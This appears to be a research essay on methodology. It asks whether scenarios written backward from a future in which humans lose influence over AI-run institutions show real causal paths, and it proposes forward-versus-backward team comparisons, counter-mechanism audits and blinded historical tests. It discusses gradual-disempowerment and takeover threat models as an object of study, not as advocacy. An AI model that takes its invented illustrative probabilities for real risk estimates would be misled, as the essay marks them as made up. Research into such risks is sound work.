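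In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) studied how long people expect a task to take, which they usually underestimate. In four experiments, participants planned backward, forward or in no specified direction, then predicted when they would finish. Planning backward led them to predict later finish times in all four experiments, and in the fourth these predictions were less biased.

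This fits poorly with the idea that backward planners ignore obstacles, since ignoring obstacles should make a task seem quicker. Perhaps planning backward makes people more confident that they will finish but less optimistic about when. The effect on timing would be more useful here because the date of the reference end state is fixed. An analyst who gave each step a realistic length might find that the first step had to happen in 2019, and would then have to drop the path.

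These tasks are very different from explaining the reference end state, though. A student planning an essay wants to finish it, controls most of the steps, and soon learns whether the plan worked. None of that is true of someone explaining how a country lost its influence over AI-run institutions. Motivation isn't much help to that person either, because they need to know whether the steps are right.

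### What each direction can show

A scenario written backward from disempowerment ends there whatever the present evidence is, so its ending doesn't show that the evidence points that way. A scenario written forward, without aiming at disempowerment, might end somewhere else. Suppose forward scenarios end in disempowerment 60 percent of the time if present evidence points that way and 30 percent of the time if it doesn't. One scenario that ends this way would then double the odds that the evidence points to disempowerment. For a backcast, both figures are 100 percent, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if the forward writer already expected disempowerment and would have written it regardless.

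A forward story that never reaches disempowerment is weak evidence of safety, because a path to the reference end state has to continue until 2040 and few writers can extend a story that far. *AI 2027* describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, since that part could mostly extend existing trends. By the time it reaches the October 2027 vote, it compares the task to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

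Choosing the most likely event at each step also makes a long story too normal. Lifland gave Filan the example of something extraordinary that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once is about 67 percent over three years and more than 99 percent over fourteen. Lifland thinks his team probably should have included more such events.

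A scenario written forward can also easily miss slow changes, because no single step seems worth recording. If a finance ministry stops hiring analysts, no single month contains an event the writer would think to include. Someone who works backward from a government that can't draft its own budget has to explain how it lost its analysts.

Two separate groups could each work in one direction. One would write forward from 2026 to 2040 without knowing the reference end state. The other would work backward from that end state, using the same facts about the present. Someone outside both groups would then compare their accounts of a year in between, such as 2033.

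The disagreements between the two groups might be the most useful part. In the earlier finance ministry example, hiring stops in 2030 and 146 of the 200 analysts remain by 2033. Suppose the forward group expects the ministry to keep hiring and to have 190 analysts that year. Even if the ministry then stopped hiring and lost a tenth of its analysts each year, it would have about 91 in 2040, enough to draft a budget without AI. The backward group would have to explain a faster loss or give up that path.

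When the first two groups agree on a step, a third group is needed to work backward from a 2050 in which people can still get decisions changed. All three might say that AI handles most benefit claims by 2033, in which case that step wouldn't help predict which future follows. But suppose an agency ends its drills for paying claims without AI in four of ten forward stories, eight of ten paths to the reference end state, and only one of ten paths to the better 2050. That step would deserve attention because people writing forward from the present reached it without knowing where it was supposed to lead, and it rarely appeared on the way to the better future.

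Finding enough good writers could be difficult. Kokotajlo told Sun that a contest for alternative scenarios drew only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. Volunteers have probably also read *AI 2027* or "Gradual Disempowerment", and if two groups remember the same story, their scenarios will meet in the middle whether or not the story is true. Recruiting people who run benefits offices or nursing colleges might work better, because they are less likely to have read either and know more about the years in between.

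## How to tell a real causal path from the analyst's own assumptions

Comparing forward and backward stories checks one path at a time. How far we should trust backward reasoning in general depends on its track record. The table shows one case of each method and includes *AI 2027* as a forward scenario for comparison.

| Case | What the analyst assumes | What comes out | Did anyone check it against events? | Error it risks |
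| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy backcast: Robinson's steps | A desired energy system | A path on which supply meets demand | Partly. Quist followed up three later projects on food and land use, but looked at their influence | Taking a possible future for a likely one |
| Pre-mortem: the torpedo fuse | The plan failed | A list of reasons | Yes, against the risks people had missed in the real case | Counting hits and ignoring false alarms |
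| What If? analysis: the National Intelligence Council exercise | A bad event happened | Triggers, timing and likely culprits | No published check | Reading a strong warning as a high probability |
| Threatcasting: the 2016 West Point workshop | Someone suffers a cyberattack in 2026 | Warning flags and dated tasks | Only informally. Several flags happened | Treating that summer's news as foresight |
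| "Day After" exercise: Robot Insurgency | An attack by an unknown party | Gaps in preparation | No | Preparing only for the designers' crisis |
| Fault tree: the Reactor Safety Study | A reactor core melts | Combinations of failures and a probability | Yes, by Three Mile Island | Leaving out a cause |
| Backcast of the reference end state | Nobody can change decisions from 2040 to 2049 | Five dated links | Not yet. The first link is due in 2028 | Returning to the argument it started from |
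| Forward scenario: *AI 2027* | The present, plus the writers' expectations | Two endings | Partly. Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace | Leaving out anything unlikely at each step |

The torpedo and reactor cases are the only thorough checks of a backward method here, and their results differ. In the torpedo case, the pre-mortem teams named causes that people at the time had missed, while the reactor analysts poorly represented a cause that soon mattered. Both cases involved machines, and investigators could find out what had gone wrong.

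In all the backward cases, the analyst fixes an outcome and searches for a cause that would lead to it. A successful search shows that the outcome could follow from that cause, but not how likely the cause is or how often it leads to a different outcome.

### Causes of effects

Statisticians distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010) traces this distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843. "What does smoking do to health?" is a forward question, because the researcher picks the cause in advance. "Why did violent crime fall?" is a reverse question, because the researcher starts with the effect and looks for its causes. "Forward" and "reverse" describe the order of the reasoning, not the order of events, so a historian who estimates the effect of one particular cause of a past event is also reasoning forward.

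In *Why ask why?*, Gelman and Imbens (2013) argue that a reverse question generally has no well-defined answer, even for someone who has all possible data. For example, taller people earn more. One researcher might explain this by childhood nutrition and another by adult health, and both could be right. They still think reverse questions are worth asking, because such questions draw attention to something the existing model can't explain. If a town has an unexpected number of cancers, researchers may find that there is a carcinogen there, that the residents differ from other people in some way, or that one town among thousands was bound to have a high count.

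That argument began with a count of the cancers, whereas backcasting from disempowerment begins with an end state that nobody has observed, so there is no anomaly to show that a forecaster's model is wrong. The exercise can still show that the model is incomplete, for example because it leaves out a ministry's trained staff. Adding them could improve the model even if the end state never comes about.

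The next step is to turn the new cause into a forward question about its effects. Gelman and Imbens borrow a business example from the statistician Kaiser Fung. When a company's sales suddenly drop, its executives can list possible reasons, such as a television advertisement that people disliked or coupons that arrived late. They can also vary the advertising between regions and measure how each kind affects sales.

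A government could do the same with the drills in which staff pay benefit claims without AI. Suppose it randomly assigns 20 of 40 agencies to continue the drills and lets the other 20 stop. Three years later, 18 of the agencies that continued can pay claims for a week without AI, compared with 9 of those that stopped. That would be good evidence that stopping the drills causes a loss of capacity, and it wouldn't matter that the idea came from a gloomy story about 2050. But the experiment would test only one link in the story's causal path. Gelman calls forward research more doable but more limited, and says that reverse questions are often more interesting.

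### The best story and the likeliest path

Suppose there are two known paths to the reference end state. On path A, governments sign a treaty in 2033 that hands budgets, courts and policing to a single AI system, with no way to withdraw. This is unlikely, but if it happens it nearly always leads to the end state. On path B, one agency after another stops training staff. This is much more likely, but most agencies notice and recover. The date and likelihoods are invented.

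| Path | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then leads to the end state | Chance of both | Share of the end state's total chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: the treaty | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 29% |
| B: lapsed training | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 49% |
| Everything else | 68% | 2% | 1.4% | 22% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If $E$ is the end state, the probability that the world took path A, given that it reached $E$, is

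$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A)\,P(E \mid A)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.68 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.018}{0.0616} \approx 0.29.$$

Path B is the more likely explanation of the end state, but Path A makes the better story. Path A has a date and a signing ceremony, and each event leads naturally to the next. A story seems convincing mainly because its end follows from its beginning, which is what the 90 percent in the third column measures. Path B is harder to write because it usually leads to a different outcome, and the writer has to explain why nobody restarted the training. More than a fifth of the total belongs to paths the analyst hasn't described.

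A small change in one estimate can change the ranking. If another analyst gives the treaty a 5 percent chance instead of 2, and takes the extra 3 points from "everything else", path A's share rises to 51 percent and it becomes the main path. Nobody can measure the difference between a 2 and a 5 percent chance of such a treaty, so two careful analysts could easily disagree about which path matters most.

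The shares also don't indicate how worried to be. In this example, the end state has about a 6 percent chance overall. If every figure in the third column were a hundred times smaller, that chance would be about 0.06 percent, but the last column would not change.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

Political scientists have made a version of this mistake with real countries. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) reexamined the claim that repressing labor unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied a few of the fastest-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and found that all five governments tightly controlled labor. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 for repression and found that slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often. Repression accounted for only about 7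 percent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

A researcher can make the same mistake without directly choosing cases by their outcome. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. But those countries grew unusually fast, so choosing cases by region was close to choosing them by growth. Someone who studies loss of influence only in the most automated institutions, such as trading firms, may be making a similar mistake.

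Stories of disempowerment all have the same outcome. Suppose AI handles most benefit claims by 2033 in 95 percent of them, and in 90 percent of stories in which people keep their influence. If these percentages also held for real futures, seeing this step happen would raise the chance of disempowerment only from 6.2 percent to 6.5 percent. A step that appears in 60 percent of the disempowerment stories and 10 percent of the others would raise it from 6.2 percent to 28 percent, although it is much less common in the disempowerment stories than the first step.

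The common step would be more informative if it failed to happen. It is missing from 5 percent of the bad stories and 10 percent of the good ones, so its absence would roughly halve the chance of the end state, to 3.2 percent. A list of steps that occur in nearly every disempowerment story can therefore be of some use, mainly because a step's absence is a reason to worry less. All this assumes that the stories resemble the futures they describe.

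Geddes also tested the first step in Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution, a military threat from abroad. Skocpol had based the theory on France, Russia and China, and had compared them with other countries at later steps but not at this one. Geddes therefore looked at Latin American countries whose landowners and villages fitted the rest of the theory, and checked whether revolutions came within twenty years of a defeat that cost a country territory or led to an invasion. Bolivia had a revolution after such a defeat, but seven other defeats were not followed by one, and two revolutions happened without a defeat. Geddes doesn't claim to have refuted Skocpol, since the countries weren't a random sample and the measure of threat was crude. Still, comparisons at later steps can make a whole causal chain look well tested when no comparison has been made at the first.

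The choice of final year can also affect the conclusion. Albert Hirschman's study of Chilean inflation ended in 1961, after the annual rate had fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent and then risen to 10 percent. He suggested that competing groups would eventually learn that pushing prices up was futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. The reference end state also stops at a low point, in this case for human power, so an analyst could continue the scenario to 2060 and see whether people stay powerless.

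*Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, argues that researchers need to worry about this bias even when they want to explain only one case. This seems right, and it applies to an analyst explaining one imagined future. Claiming that lapsed training caused a particular loss of influence implies that things would have gone differently if the training had continued. The analyst can't support that claim by studying only futures in which the loss occurred.

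Geddes still thinks studies that select cases by outcome are ideal for working out in detail how something happens, and that they can suggest causes, but these studies can't test the theories they suggest.

### When another path replaces the blocked one

Path B accounts for 49 percent of the end state's chance, but blocking it would cut that chance by less than 49 percent even in the best case, because the futures that would have taken path B would take other paths, which can still lead to the end state. If parliament makes agencies keep training their staff, and those futures join "everything else", the chance of the end state falls from 6.2 to 3.8 percent.

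But agencies stopped training people because they wanted to save money, and the law doesn't remove that motive. They might still avoid training anyone by handing whole services over to companies the law doesn't cover. Suppose this happens in 80 percent of the futures that would have followed path B, and that it also leads to the end state 10 percent of the time. The total risk then falls only to 5.7 percent. Blocking the treaty would lower it to 4.4 percent if nothing replaced the treaty, so the less likely path can be the better one to block.

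A backward story contains only one path, so it hides other ways of reaching the same outcome. If the writer removes a step, the story stops, which makes that step look decisive even if another could have replaced it. Such a substitution is more likely when one cause, such as pressure to cut costs, can push events along several paths.

One response is to intervene later, where several causal paths meet. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers, and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. It places much of the risk management downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Income support would prevent that outcome, but not the reference end state, in which people already live comfortably. A yearly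 test of whether each essential service can carry out a court's order against its AI system would suit the reference end state better. The test could catch the problem whether the agency had stopped training staff or had hired a company that never trained any.

Researchers could also study substitution now. If some cities restrict automated decisions on benefits and others don't, researchers could check whether the cities with restrictions keep more trained caseworkers or mostly move the work to contractors.

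### A backcast from the opposite end state

To test the method itself, researchers could have one team explain the reference end state and another explain its opposite. In the opposite state, people live just as comfortably in 2050, but over the same ten years they reverse 60 of 300 consequential decisions. Both teams would get the same evidence and two weeks to work. Judges who don't know the purpose of the study would then count how many links in each causal chain rest on a record that someone could look up.

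If the two chains are equally well supported, the coherence of the first is no evidence that it is real. If the second team instead keeps getting stuck on one step, such as how a ministry without trained staff could obey a court, that is some evidence that the first chain is a real causal path, especially if a team of optimists gets stuck in the same place. The teams could still be stuck because they lack imagination, so it would be sensible to have several teams work on each outcome.

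No published study seems to have given separate teams opposite versions of 2050 and equal time to explain how each came about. *AI 2027* comes closest, with its good and bad endings, but the same people wrote both. Hirt and Markman asked people to explain more than one outcome, but they measured how this affected participants' beliefs, not how sound the explanations were.

### Teams with different beliefs

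A second test would be to give the same facts to teams that start with different beliefs. Researchers have tried something similar with statistical analysis, though the results are disputed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before the analysis, the researchers stated their views on immigration laws. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

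Among anti-immigration teams, 11.9 percent of estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 percent among pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau attribute about two-thirds of the difference between these teams' results to five choices about how to set up the analysis. A team could reach the answer it preferred without inventing data, through choices that looked technical. Backcasters have far more freedom because they choose the events as well as the analysis.

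Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. In *A lack of robustness in robustness checking*, Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and note that they had acknowledged the small sample. They stand by their conclusions, and the dispute is still open.

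Whoever is right, the teams' estimates varied enormously. So if one worried team and one skeptical team produced different backcasts, that wouldn't show that their beliefs caused the difference. A better design would use perhaps eight teams of each kind, ask each team for ten causes of the reference end state, and compare the lists. If like-minded teams share six causes on average and opposed teams share two, the lists depend heavily on belief. If both figures are about five, the facts probably influence the lists more than belief does, although the teams may also have read the same books. If hardly any two lists overlap, the method mostly produces noise.

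Researchers shouldn't judge such a test by whether anyone changes their mind, because people can learn from each other and still keep their overall view. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI, and neither group materially changed the other's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with people they disagreed with. About 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. These projects show that opposed groups will work together, but neither tested backward reasoning.

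### A counter-mechanism at every link

An analyst working alone can apply the third test. For every link in the chain, they name the strongest mechanism they can find that could block it, explain why that mechanism fails, and cite evidence. The military historian Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares technology to an open door that people decide whether to walk through. He finds human agency both in inventing a technology and in deciding to use it, which suggests looking for opposition in at least those two places at each link.

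Several weak counter-mechanisms can together make a path unlikely. Suppose each of the five links in the backcast from 2050 faces one counter-mechanism with an independent 30 percent chance of stopping it. The path then survives with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent. With two such counter-mechanisms at each link, the probability falls to about 3 percent. A writer who overlooks one counter-mechanism per link can therefore make the path look about six times as likely as it is.

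A causal path is more likely to be real if the analyst's explanations for why counter-mechanisms failed rest on records that a skeptic can check, such as how often courts enforced their orders against automated agencies. If the analyst claims that "competition" defeats every counter-mechanism but cites no evidence, the path mostly restates what the analyst already believed.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the strength of the evidence for an outcome separately from the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose that 30 percent of the weight of evidence supports a link, 20 percent counts against it, and the rest settles nothing. The link then has a "belief" of 0.3 and a "plausibility" of 0.8. A single estimate of 50 percent would hide that half of the evidence is uninformative. The method doesn't supply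 the weights, though, and an analyst who has assumed the outcome may give too much weight to the supporting evidence.

Some writers have done part of this. Kulveit and colleagues name protest, cultural "antibodies" and officials who refuse orders, and argue that AI would weaken each. Jedlička adds other social processes but doesn't match them to particular links. He also points to work that leaves opposition out, including a model of self-improving AI that "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Nobody seems to have gone through a complete path to disempowerment link by link and had someone else score the explanations.

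### Past losses of influence with the outcome withheld

Historical cases allow a harder test because their outcomes are known. Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with oil states, so researchers could take twenty countries that found oil, disguise their names, and prepare a file on each that ends just before the oil money arrived. Choosing countries because they found oil, rather than because their citizens lost influence, avoids the selection bias that Geddes describes.

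Backcasting could be tested on past cases. For each country, one team assumes that citizens had lost most of their influence thirty years after a chosen date and explains why. Another team works forward from the same date without being told an outcome. Historians then compare both lists of causes with what happened. If, in the countries where citizens did lose influence, the backward teams named more of the real causes without naming more false ones, that would be evidence that backcasting finds real causes rather than repeating the analysts' assumptions.

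The countries where citizens kept their influence provide a second check, because the backward teams will have explained a loss there that never happened. Suppose citizens really lost influence in ten of the twenty countries, and judges who don't know which ones choose the ten backward stories they find most convincing. By luck alone, they would choose five of the real losses on average, and eight or more only about 1 percent of the time. If they do no better than luck, how convincing a story seems doesn't help distinguish a real causal path from an invented one.

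The torpedo experiment is the closest anyone has come to the full test. Fischhoff gave people false outcomes for a real war, but he measured how likely and obvious those outcomes seemed. No one appears to have tried the full test on a society's loss of influence.

This test would be difficult to run well. Educated participants may recognize Norway under any name, and a language model was probably trained on all twenty histories. Removing the details that identify a country could also remove the ones that mattered. Oil money replaced taxes but didn't do the ministries' work, as AI might, so a team that reasoned backward successfully about oil states might still miss whatever is new about AI.
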